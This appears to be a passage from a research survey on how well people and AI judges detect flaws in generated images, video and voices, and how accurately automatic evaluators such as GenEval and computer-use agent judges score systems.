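| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.3 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with ordinary fine-tuning | 34.0 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with TRAVL | 52.7 | 47.3 |

The table doesn't include people's accuracy, but people selected the generated videos because they could see something wrong in them. The untrained models accepted most of these videos as real. LLaVA-NeXT's 98.7% on real videos is therefore little evidence that it can see such flaws, since a model that called every video real would do just as well.

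GPT-4o, instructed to be strict, also graded the answers by matching each one to an option. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.0% on the real videos, where human graders had marked all of its answers correct. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same, but a developer who used only the automatic grades would have underestimated all of them.

### What the TRAVL training gains

TRAVL is a training method that helps a model follow objects through a video. Many video models encode each frame separately, which makes it hard for them to notice that a ball has jumped between frames. TRAVL uses a tracking program to follow small patches from frame to frame. It adds layers that compare patches within a frame, and layers that compare each patch only with others on the same track. Motamed and colleagues trained these layers, and the connection to the language model, on 3,482 real and generated videos.

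With TRAVL, LLaVA-NeXT explained the problem correctly in 52.7% of the generated videos, up from 3.3%. But its score on real videos fell from 98.7% to 47.3%, which offset the gain, and its average over the two sets went from 51% to 50%.

The model improved more clearly on a simpler test, in which it only had to label each video plausible or implausible. Its average score over the two sets was 54% before training, 64% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same videos and 71% with TRAVL. Most of the gain therefore came from the training data, with a smaller but useful contribution from the tracking layers. The trained model still called 43% of the real videos implausible.

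Every implausible video in ImplausiBench is generated and every plausible one is real, so a model could label the videos correctly just by recognizing the look of generated footage. That would not help it judge a video generator, whose outputs are all generated. The marked explanations are better evidence of whether the model detects implausibility, because they had to describe what went wrong in the video.

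### Judging generated robot videos

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only generated videos. Its benchmark has 800 videos from ten generators, showing robots and human hands handling objects. People rated each video from 1 to 5 on whether it was physically plausible and, separately, on whether it carried out the instruction. A video can score well on one and badly on the other, for example if a robot moves realistically but never finishes packing a box.

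The researchers compared 29 existing model judges with the human ratings. GPT-5.5's ratings of physical plausibility correlated at 0.49 with people's, so they account for about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings. Judges built specifically for video reached at most 0.42. In one video, GPT-5.5 missed duplicated stickers and extra hands. Another judge marked a robot's task at a refrigerator as complete although the door stayed closed, and Qwen3-VL-32B classified a bottle as on its target when it had landed beside the target.

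Ma and colleagues raised a small Qwen model's overall correlation from 0.40 to 0.72 by training it on about 12,000 videos with human-checked scores. The best commercial model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 0.63. Some of the trained model's advantage may come from learning how these annotators use the scale, since the same group labelled the training videos and the benchmark. But it also improved on two outside benchmarks, so it learned something more general too. It remained weaker at judging physical plausibility (0.65) than instruction following (0.78).

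In *PhysicsLENS* (2026), many models were near chance when asked directly whether a video was physically plausible, but eight of the ten improved when asked about specific physics errors. On one group of videos in the same paper, a method that gave every video from the same generator the same score agreed with people slightly better than the full evaluator did. A high agreement score could therefore mean only that a judge has learned to recognize the better generators.

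### Choosing the best of sixteen videos

A judge whose scores correlate weakly with people's ratings might still be good enough to pick the best of several videos. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by generating 16 continuations of a real scene and having a judge choose one. They scored the choice by how closely its motion matched what happened next in the real scene.

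Videos from the generator MAGI-1 scored 29.8 on average without selection. The average was 30.2 when Qwen3-VL chose the videos and 25.0 when the older Qwen2.5-VL chose them, which is worse than picking at random. The researchers also tried V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video to predict a compressed description of the next frames. Choosing the video whose later frames were closest to its predictions raised the score to 36.6. The results for OpenAI's Sora 2 followed the same pattern.

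The 16 videos therefore included better ones that the vision-language models failed to find. This failure also matters when such models' scores are used in training, as in *ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a generator of robot videos on a reward model that had learned from GPT-4o's scores.

### What falls between the frames

A video judge usually receives a sample of still frames. *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video generators, uses a plausibility judge that receives two frames per second. If a ball disappears for a fifth of a second, the chance that at least one sampled frame falls within that gap is 20% at one frame per second, 40% at two, and 100% at eight.

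Some errors in a video can't be detected from a single frame. If a cup jumps instantly across a table, each frame shows an ordinary cup in an ordinary place. If the frames are a second apart, someone could have moved the cup between them. The jump looks impossible only when the frames are too close together for a hand to have moved the cup in time.

Models limit how many frames they accept, which restricts how far developers can raise the frame rate. At eight frames per second, a video reaches a 128-frame limit after 16 seconds. *Moment-Video* (2026), which tests models on very brief events, compares one frame per second with eight and spaces the frames further apart when a video would exceed the limit. The higher rate helped some models, but accuracy at detecting, counting and describing the events remained low. Most models also received more frames in total, so the gains don't come from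 the rate alone.

The clearest way to tell whether a model's errors come from missing frames or poor perception is to give people the same frames. *Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)* (2026) describes a test in which clinicians and models looked for signs of seizures in video at two frames per second. The clinicians scored only 0.52 out of 1 on eye blinking, so the sampling had removed some of the evidence. But the models did worse than the clinicians on the same frames, so that difference must come from the models. Raising the rate to ten frames per second improved the models' average score by only 0.08.

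In *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026), a judge's average scores for video generators hardly changed whether it saw two, four or eight frames per second. This supports using two frames per second to compare generators, but it doesn't show that this rate is enough to catch brief defects, because the averages would also stay the same if the judge missed those defects at every rate.

*Omni-Judge* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It tested how well a model judges whether sound and picture are in time with each other, a task that should require many frames. The judge did best at two frames per second for videos from Sora 2 and at five for videos from Google's Veo 3. Even at five frames per second, its ratings of the Veo 3 videos had a correlation of only about 0.10 with human ratings. The researchers suggest that the judge had trouble with higher rates because its training used low ones.

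Detail can also disappear within a frame. *Artifact-Bench* (2026), on defects in generated video, points out that a defect may cover only a tiny part of the picture and get lost when the model compresses the image. A judge with a fixed input limit can take in more frames only if they are less sharp, but it may need both more frames and sharper ones to catch a sixth finger that appears for a tenth of a second.

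## What human viewers and listeners can detect

Many of the scores so far use human choices as the right answer, but people also miss things in images and recordings. A simple way to measure this is to ask people whether an item is real or generated. The researchers know where each item came from, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's perception. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in most of these tests.

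People have generally been poor at detecting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Non-experts averaged 55.5% accuracy, according to *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026). *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) gives the average for audio alone as 62%, but notes that this estimate is based on only eight results and has a wide margin of error.

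### Images

In recent studies, people's accuracy at distinguishing AI-generated images from real ones ranges from near chance to 85%, and much of the difference probably comes from the choice of images. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits from a pool of 70 photographs and 140 imitations of them by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. They averaged 85.2%. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 deliberately difficult images, some real and some generated by Midjourney, and 165 people averaged 54%.

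Some generated faces look more real than photographs. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people a photograph next to a face from the generator StyleGAN3 and asked which one wasn't real. Typical adults were right 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, scored 54%, not clearly better than guessing.

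The best models now do better than people on at least one of these tests. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models on 198 of the portraits that Kim and Kim had used. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and four of the models.

| Observer | Photographs | Generated portraits |
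|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5 | 87.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8 | 96.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.5 | 18.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.8% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for people in their sixties. But most of the models favoured one answer much more than people did. Opus 4.8 labelled most of the real photographs as generated, so its 96.2% accuracy on generated portraits is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. The models also changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits over six runs with different labelled examples in the prompt, partly because of random variation.

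Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell real from generated from the tendency to prefer one answer. If H is the share of generated items that someone calls generated, and F is the share of real items that they call generated, their sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who can't tell real from generated has a d′ of 0, whichever answer they prefer. On the portraits, d′ was about 2.4 for people in their twenties, 3.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4 for Fable 5. Despite its higher d′, Fable 5 averaged 88.6% accuracy, the same as people in their twenties, because it labelled too many photographs as generated.

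### Voices

People often mistake cloned voices for real ones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. In a separate test, listeners who heard a real voice and its clone judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time.

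In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 listeners called 58% of ElevenLabs clones human and 62% of real voices human. Their d′ was 0.10, which is consistent with no ability to tell the two apart. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every recording. Listeners might have done better with those clues, though a scammer could also remove them from a clone.

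Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, reused those voices with 172 young adults, who scored 54.0% on them and 65.5% on faces from Adobe Firefly. Those who did well on faces were hardly better than others on voices, so a developer can't assume that an annotator who is good at judging images will also be good at judging audio.

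Experts can also miss synthetic speech. Malinka and colleagues tested two of the three forensic voice examiners who regularly do this kind of casework in the Czech Republic. In fully synthetic English recordings, the examiners caught 94% of the sentences from YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, but only 65% of those from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs. Their detection rate also fell in Czech, from 84% to 63%, so unfamiliarity with English can't fully explain the drop.

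The two examiners behind the 63% made opposite errors. One recognized all 16 genuine Czech sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 sentences from full ElevenLabs clones. The other caught all 16 cloned sentences but called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. Two examiners are too few to show how common either error is. Their usual software could not reliably distinguish clones from genuine recordings, because it estimates whether two recordings come from the same speaker, and a good clone resembles the speaker. Two of the four full ElevenLabs clones scored within the range of the genuine recordings, and the examiner who used the software did not flag them as synthetic.

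### Video

People can tell AI-generated video from real video around 60% of the time. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.66.

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found a similar average of 60% among 87 people, but results varied widely by type of clip. People recognized 79% of the clips that LTX-Video had animated from a still image and only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a text description. Each method used a different generator and supplied just six clips, so it's unclear whether the method or the generator made the difference. The paper's averages imply a bias towards assuming that clips are real, since people judged slightly fewer than half of them to be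 synthetic, but the paper describes the opposite bias.

Results were comparable for a much larger collection of videos about crisis events. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of about 17,850 videos. They were right in 60.3% of judgments on generated videos and 71.9% on real ones. Reviewers could also answer "uncertain", which counted as incorrect, so guessing among the three answers would score below 50%.

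### Time, screen size and training

More time helps people find flaws. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) describes a website where 50,444 people judged whether images were photographs or generated by models such as Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The site randomly varied how long each image stayed on the screen. People recognized 72% of generated images after one second, 77% after five and 82% after twenty. Accuracy on photographs levelled off at about 77% after five seconds. For one generated image, accuracy rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty.

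Extra time helped most with objects that couldn't work as drawn, such as a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. It helped less with strange anatomy and waxy skin, which people can often spot at a glance. The randomized experiment is better evidence on viewing time than the study by Ivory and colleagues, which showed every face for 2.75 seconds. They suggest that longer viewing may add little, because their participants beat chance in that time.

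None of these experiments tested zooming directly. The closest evidence is that Kim and Kim's participants scored 3.65 percentage points higher on computers than on phones. They used their own devices, and relatively few older people used computers, so age may explain part of the difference. Zooming would presumably help most with small defects such as garbled print, but it can't reveal detail that the image file doesn't contain.

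Training people to spot generated faces has mixed results. Gray and colleagues gave people about five minutes of instruction on typical flaws, with ten practice faces and feedback. Trained super-recognizers caught 64% of generated faces shown one at a time, compared with 41% for untrained ones, and their sensitivity (d′) was 0.74 instead of 0.02. Trained typical adults caught 51%, compared with 31% for untrained ones, but their d′ was still about zero because they also judged about half of the real faces to be generated. For typical adults, training only removed the misleading impression that generated faces looked more real than photographs of actual people.

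In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), showing people a few labelled examples raised their accuracy on generated images from 42% to 56% and on real ones from 78% to 82%. Since both figures rose, people weren't just calling more images generated. Training people to detect synthetic voices may be harder. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

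Even with help, people remain far from reliable. In a meta-analysis by Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, detection averaged 62.2% across experiments that tried to improve it. Training people to look for particular flaws also stops working once generators no longer produce those flaws.

### Hands and impossible motion

People still seem better than models at noticing visibly wrong bodies and movements. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts*, 84% of responses correctly identified a picture of three students with malformed fingers as generated. Model judges miss such errors. GPT-5.5, for example, overlooked extra hands in a robot video. People were also far better than models at counting in CounterCount's altered images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to explain most of the physics violations that people spotted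 in ImplausiBench's generated videos.

This comparison is indirect because people and models mostly saw different material and had different tasks. Newer models may also do better. The portraits show that the advantage doesn't extend to everything people can see.

People also pay more attention to some kinds of flaws than others. When participants on the website explained why an image looked generated, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned objects that couldn't work. When the researchers examined the harder images, they found object flaws in 59% and anatomical flaws in 51%. The comments covered easier images too, so the figures aren't fully comparable. Still, if annotators mainly check hands and faces, a generator trained on their labels will get much less correction for errors in objects such as straps and guitar strings.

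### A feature that experts cannot see

Sometimes a model can detect something in an image that no expert can see. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) first showed that models could identify patients' recorded race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do.

Suppose a model gives a patient's race and a radiologist has to check the answer using only the X-ray. The radiologist doesn't know what feature to look for, so a larger screen or more time won't help. If the model highlights part of the lung, the radiologist can look there but still can't tell whether that area supports the answer, so agreeing or disagreeing would be a guess.

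There are other ways to check such a claim:

- **Records and outcomes.** Researchers can compare the model's answers with the race in patients' records. For a diagnosis, they could wait for a biopsy or see how the disease develops. This measures how often the model is right but not what it uses.
- **Repeat measurement.** A hospital could compare X-rays of the same patient from two machines. If the model's answer changes, it may be responding to the machine. If the answer stays the same, it could still be consistently wrong.
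- **Controlled alteration.** Researchers can crop the image, blur it or change its contrast, then see whether the model's accuracy falls. This helps to locate the feature, even if nobody can see it.

Later work altered images during training. *Drop the shortcuts* starts from the hypothesis that models learn shortcuts, features that happen to go with a label in the training data. The researchers used 194,359 chest X-rays from 44,953 patients and trained some models on altered copies. Those models were worse at detecting race, and the gap in their diagnostic error rates between racial groups was 5.45% smaller. The alterations seem to have disrupted something the models were using, which fits the hypothesis, but the result doesn't identify the feature, and most of the gap remained.

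In *Is this real?*, people were close to chance at telling real faces from fake ones in still images, while a trained classifier was highly accurate. The researchers could confirm that the classifier was right only because they already knew which faces were fake.

### What poor perception does to labels

When annotators misperceive something, a judge that perceives it correctly will seem to be wrong. Suppose annotators label portraits as real or generated and are right with probability h, while a judge is right with probability j. If their errors are independent, they will agree with probability

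hj + (1 − h)(1 − j)

GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 92.8% of the time. If each item had one label from a person in their twenties, the model would agree with about 83% of the labels, but with labels from people in their sixties, agreement would fall to about 64%. A judge that copied the older group's labels, including the mistakes, would score 100% on agreement but be right only 66% of the time, so a developer who used agreement with those labels to choose between the two judges would pick the worse one.

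Combining several labels helps only if people are right more often than not. For the clips that Veo 3 made from text, individual viewers were right 43% of the time. If three such viewers judged independently, the majority would be right about 40% of the time, and only 30% of their unanimous labels would be correct. High agreement between annotators, as on the pairs kept for Multimodal RewardBench 2, is therefore not enough by itself to show that the labels are correct.

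Annotators' perceptual errors matter more for questions of fact, such as whether a hand has five fingers or a speaker sounds angry, than for questions of taste, where their preference may be what the developer wants to measure. Even the human listeners in Miller and colleagues' speech test often misjudged the tone of a single utterance.

Selecting outputs with such labels also favours flaws that people overlook. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts*, researchers picked the most realistic images by eye, and the public found these harder to detect than 84% of the unselected images from the same prompts. A reward model trained on human choices could make the same kind of selection automatically, at a much larger scale.

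Discarding labels that annotators are unsure about would work less well for voices than for faces. On a five-point scale, Ivory and colleagues' participants gave an average confidence of 3.83 when they were right about a face and 3.51 when they were wrong. For voices, the averages were 3.83 and 3.74, so confidence was almost no guide to accuracy. A better method is to include items whose answers are known and measure how often each annotator gets them right. *VIPBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people perceive voice identity, uses 900 of its 9,800 pairs of recordings for this.

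## Automatic evaluators in regular use

Developers usually check an automatic evaluator against human judgments once, when it is new, and then use it for years. As the systems it scores improve, they produce images unlike the ones used to check it. The best-documented case is GenEval, a 2023 test of whether image generators follow their prompts. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and many other generators have used it to report progress.

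### How GenEval scores an image

GenEval has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of three apples". Each describes one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given relative position, or two objects with a colour each. An object detector trained on COCO, the photographs also used for CHAIR, finds and outlines the objects in the generated image. For number prompts, the program counts the detections. For colours, it masks the background around an object and uses CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a text, to choose the best-fitting colour. For positions, it compares the coordinates of the boxes around the two objects.

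Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe some weaknesses of GenEval in *GenEval 2*. The program has trouble masking the background of objects with holes, which affects its judgement of their colour. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail, because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much. Still, when GenEval came out, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

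### A gap that grew with the generators

Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments of images from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and people each accepted. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap | Gap if GenEval always misjudged 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
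| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

GenEval ranks Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people rank it first. Papers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, so errors this large can easily reverse a comparison.

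Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in the images, which look less and less like those the detector and CLIP learned from. But much of the growth could have a simpler cause. Suppose GenEval misjudges a share e of images, whether or not they are correct, and people accept a share p. GenEval's score then falls below people's by

e(2p − 1)

When half the images are correct, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out. But when nearly all are correct, there are few bad images to accept by mistake, so almost every error lowers the score. Setting e to 17%, GenEval's error rate when it came out, gives the last column of the table. The formula predicts most of Gemini's gap even if GenEval has not become any worse at judging individual images.

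A constant error rate can't fully explain the gaps, though. Gemini's gap is almost seven points larger than Qwen-Image's, even though people rated the two nearly equally. And if GenEval rejected 17% of every generator's correct images, no generator could score above 83%. Yet *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports a GenEval score of 96.4% for a system that draws 32 images per prompt and keeps the one another model rates highest. GenEval's error rate must therefore depend on what the images look like. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) notes that detectors like GenEval's often fail on artistic styles that were rare or absent in their training data.

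### An audit of the rejected images

EPIC, Mun and colleagues' system, checks each part of a prompt separately and edits or redraws the image when a part fails. It scored 90.0% on GenEval, which rejected 227 of its images. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those (84%) to be correct, including 75 of the 90 rejected on prompts with two coloured objects and all 19 rejected on prompts that asked only for one or two objects to appear. GenEval's detector found no backpack in one image that GPT-5.5 accepted as a photo of a backpack.

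The audit covered only rejections, so the 84% isn't GenEval's overall error rate and doesn't measure how many bad images GenEval accepted. When the generator is good, mistakes will make up a large share of rejections. If 98 of 100 images are correct and an evaluator rejects the two bad ones plus eight good ones, 80% of its rejections are wrong, even though it judged 92 of the 100 images correctly.

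The referee was itself a model. GPT-5.5 overlooked extra hands in a robot video, and a referee that misses defects will judge too many of the rejected images correct. But GenEval's prompts are simpler, and the human study by Kamath and colleagues also found that GenEval rejects too many images, so the direction of the result is believable, but the exact figure is less certain.

### Prompts that are hard for the generator but not for the judge

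Kamath and colleagues argue that a good test prompt must be hard for current generators but not for the judge. If the prompt is easy for generators, they all pass, and if it is hard for the judge, the score partly measures the judge's mistakes. A test can meet both conditions when it is new and stop meeting them later, because the generators change while the judge stays the same.

Their replacement, GenEval 2, makes prompts hard by combining simple requirements. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. Each of the 800 prompts has three to ten requirements. According to human annotators, Gemini's images met 84.4% of the individual requirements, but only 31.0% met every requirement in their prompt.

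The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, turns each requirement into a question for a vision-language model. It records the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so the score reflects the model's confidence. The ordinary average of these probabilities estimates the fraction of requirements the image meets. To score the prompt as a whole, Soft-TIFA uses the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of the N probabilities, because one low value reduces it more than it reduces the ordinary average.

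Suppose the model gives 0.95 to four requirements and 0.30 to the fifth. The ordinary average is 0.82 and the geometric mean is 0.75. If the fifth requirement isn't met, a person would fail the whole image. This helps explain why the geometric mean was higher than the human score for all eight generators. Gemini's geometric mean was 44.6 and its human score was 31.0, an error almost as large as GenEval's but in the other direction.

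Soft-TIFA is better at ranking images than at estimating how many are correct. Given one correct and one incorrect image, it scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, an older method that uses a single question about the whole prompt, does so 92.4% of the time.

Kamath and colleagues also tested three Qwen judges released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore's single question, each judge ranked images well for generators older than itself and less well for newer ones. This is better evidence of drift than the growing gap on GenEval, because the ranking measure doesn't depend on how many images are correct. The decline also started at a different point for each judge, so newer images being harder to judge doesn't fully explain it. Asking separate questions, as Soft-TIFA does, made the decline smaller, but the test covered only eight generators, and they warn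 that Soft-TIFA could drift too.

Some checks can be unreliable even when a prompt is split into small ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 1,000 decisions by EPIC's own checker and agreed with 91.7% of the passes. But the checker had passed only 61.8% of the requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol marked as met. For requirements about actions and roles, that figure was 36.7%.

Even a single requirement can be hard for a judge to check, such as whether 23 dice add up to 131. In *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 68.4% of 117 hard questions when it answered them directly. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model first marked the relevant objects with boxes or lines, checked the marks, and left the counting and arithmetic to a program. If the marking fails repeatedly, the benchmark drops the task for that generator. This happened more often with weaker generators and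 probably inflated their scores, since some of the dropped images would have failed.

### Where Gemini and people disagree

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of a more modern evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the benchmark uses to decide whether an image meets each requirement in its prompt. The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with the majority verdict of five annotators on 1,200 cases from ten generators. They assigned a main cause to each of the 168 disagreements.

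| Main cause | Gemini wrongly accepted | Gemini wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Several conditions or logic | 20 | 28 |
| Position, relation or action | 19 | 22 |
| Borderline visual evidence | 16 | 20 |
| Text in the image | 8 | 14 |
| Subjective or vague requirement | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 73 | 95 |

Borderline visual evidence accounts for about a fifth of the disagreements, though Gemini may also have misread the image in some of the cases about position or text. Gemini did worst on the kinds of requirement that people also disagreed about, so ambiguity explains part of the rest. It can't explain everything, since a single annotator matched the majority of the other four 94.8% of the time, while Gemini matched the majority of all five 86% of the time.

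The scores published by Wang, Li and colleagues imply that people judged about 992 requirements met and 208 unmet, and that Gemini rejected about 10% of the met requirements and accepted 35% of the unmet ones. They call Gemini moderately conservative because its wrong rejections outnumber its wrong acceptances, but it had many more chances to reject wrongly because most requirements were met. The newer GPT-5.6 accepted 33% of the unmet requirements, only slightly fewer than Gemini.

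### Agents that operate computers

Computer-use agents carry out tasks by clicking and typing on a phone, a website or a desktop. Judges usually use screenshots of a run, sometimes with a list of the agent's actions, to decide whether the run succeeded. A false success is a failed run that the judge accepts, and a false failure is a successful run that it rejects.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had graduate students label 931 runs on Android phones. Depending on the model and the method, judges were wrong on 9% to 24% of them. For 205 runs from one of the sources, AndroidWorld, the published precision and recall imply these error rates:

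| Judge | False successes, as a share of failed runs | False failures, as a share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's scripted checker | 1% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 9% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14% | 6% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen are both right 88.8% of the time, but GPT-5.2 errs mostly by rejecting good runs and Qwen mostly by accepting bad ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal if the verdicts are used as rewards.

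The scripted checker reads the state of the phone instead of looking at screenshots, and it almost never accepts a failed run. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the same pattern on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. Reviewers found no failed runs among those the scripts had passed, but two reviewers agreed that 34 rejected runs had succeeded. Scripts tend to reject runs that reach the goal by a route their writers didn't expect.

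Other studies found higher error rates. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a vision-language judge accepted 15% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, 28% on OSWorld and 25% on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. It also rejected 25% to 40% of successful runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing judges with human labels on website tasks. The false-success rate was at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge.

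Rosset and colleagues built a judge with a rate of 1% to 8%. It writes a list of criteria before seeing the run, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each one. Some of the improvement may come from a newer model, since this judge uses GPT-5.2 and WebVoyager's uses GPT-4o. The researchers refined the design over 32 experiments, measuring agreement with human labels each time, so the judge might do less well on unfamiliar tasks.

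*AgentRewardBench* (2025) is a set of 1,302 web runs labelled by experts. No judge in the original tests had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of these runs, using the text of the pages without screenshots. The generative judges, which write their verdicts as text, had a precision of 77% to 89% but rejected 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Kev-4B, a specialized decision model, rejected only 12% of the successful runs, but its precision was 65%.

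### What the last screenshot leaves out

Some judges receive only the final screenshot of a run. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared this with giving judges 48 screenshots spread over the whole run. The extra screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 83.8% to 90.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 80.5% to 86.0%. Giving GPT-5-mini 192 lower-resolution screenshots, with the same total number of pixels as the 48, reduced its accuracy to 86.7%. The same trade-off between the number of frames and their resolution applies to judging video.

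Judging by the final screenshot can make a failed run look successful or a successful run look failed. If an agent sends a message and then returns to the home screen, the last screenshot shows only the home screen. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, the most common cause was relying too much on the last screenshot and missing evidence that the agent had finished earlier.

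A final screenshot can also look right when the task has failed. If the task is to find the nearest car park and the last screen shows directions to one, the judge needs the earlier list of results to tell whether it is the nearest. Qwen often missed conditions like this or accepted a half-finished task. It also made these mistakes with methods that showed it the whole run, so having the right screenshot doesn't ensure that the judge checks the condition.

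Some changes don't appear in any screenshot, and these caused 7 of the 48 shared mistakes with GPT-5-mini. A judge that can inspect the app itself might still detect them. VeriCUA, which inspects the application before writing its checks, had false-success rates of 5% to 14% and gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs.

Agents may also do things nobody asked for. For example, an agent might buy a product and add a warranty, and the order confirmation would look like a success unless the judge noticed the extra item. Rosset and colleagues, who give this example, check for such side effects separately because a list of criteria written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do. The judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* were poor at finding side effects. The generative judges had F1 scores of 27% to 34% (F1 combines precision and recall), and Kev-4B found none with a cut-off of 0.5. *OSWorld-Pro*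 (2026) has judges assess progress at every step, partly because success in long tasks depends on what happened along the way.

### Robots seen through a camera

A camera view of a robot has similar limits. For example, a picture of a jar with its lid on doesn't show whether the lid is tight. Objects can also block the view, as the robot hand did in 2017, and judges can misread what is visible, as some did with generated robot videos.

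*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill, choosing the better of two possible next steps in a virtual home, in Minecraft or in a driving scene. GPT-4o chose correctly 68.2% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. In scenes where one choice was unsafe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right only 29.9% of the time. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. The scores can't be converted into false-success rates, because the judge always chose between a better and a worse option and never had to decide whether a robot had finished its task.

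### When the system, the task and the judge all change

Kamath and colleagues could study the effect of better generators because they kept GenEval's prompts and scoring fixed. But many developers now have a language model expand each prompt before the generator receives it. Expanded prompts increased GenEval's gap from 10.1 to 15.7 points for FLUX.1-dev and reduced it from 11.0 to 7.6 for Qwen-Image. An evaluator's error can therefore change even when the generator and the evaluator stay the same.

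For agents, it is much harder to tell what has changed. When WebVoyager's judge was new, it agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, about as often as people agreed with each other. Rosset and colleagues later found a false-success rate of at least 45%, but this doesn't show that the judge got worse. The two figures measure different things, and the agents, the tasks and the model behind the judge had also changed. A commercial judge can change without getting a new name, which is one reason Kamath and colleagues recommend judges with downloadable weights.

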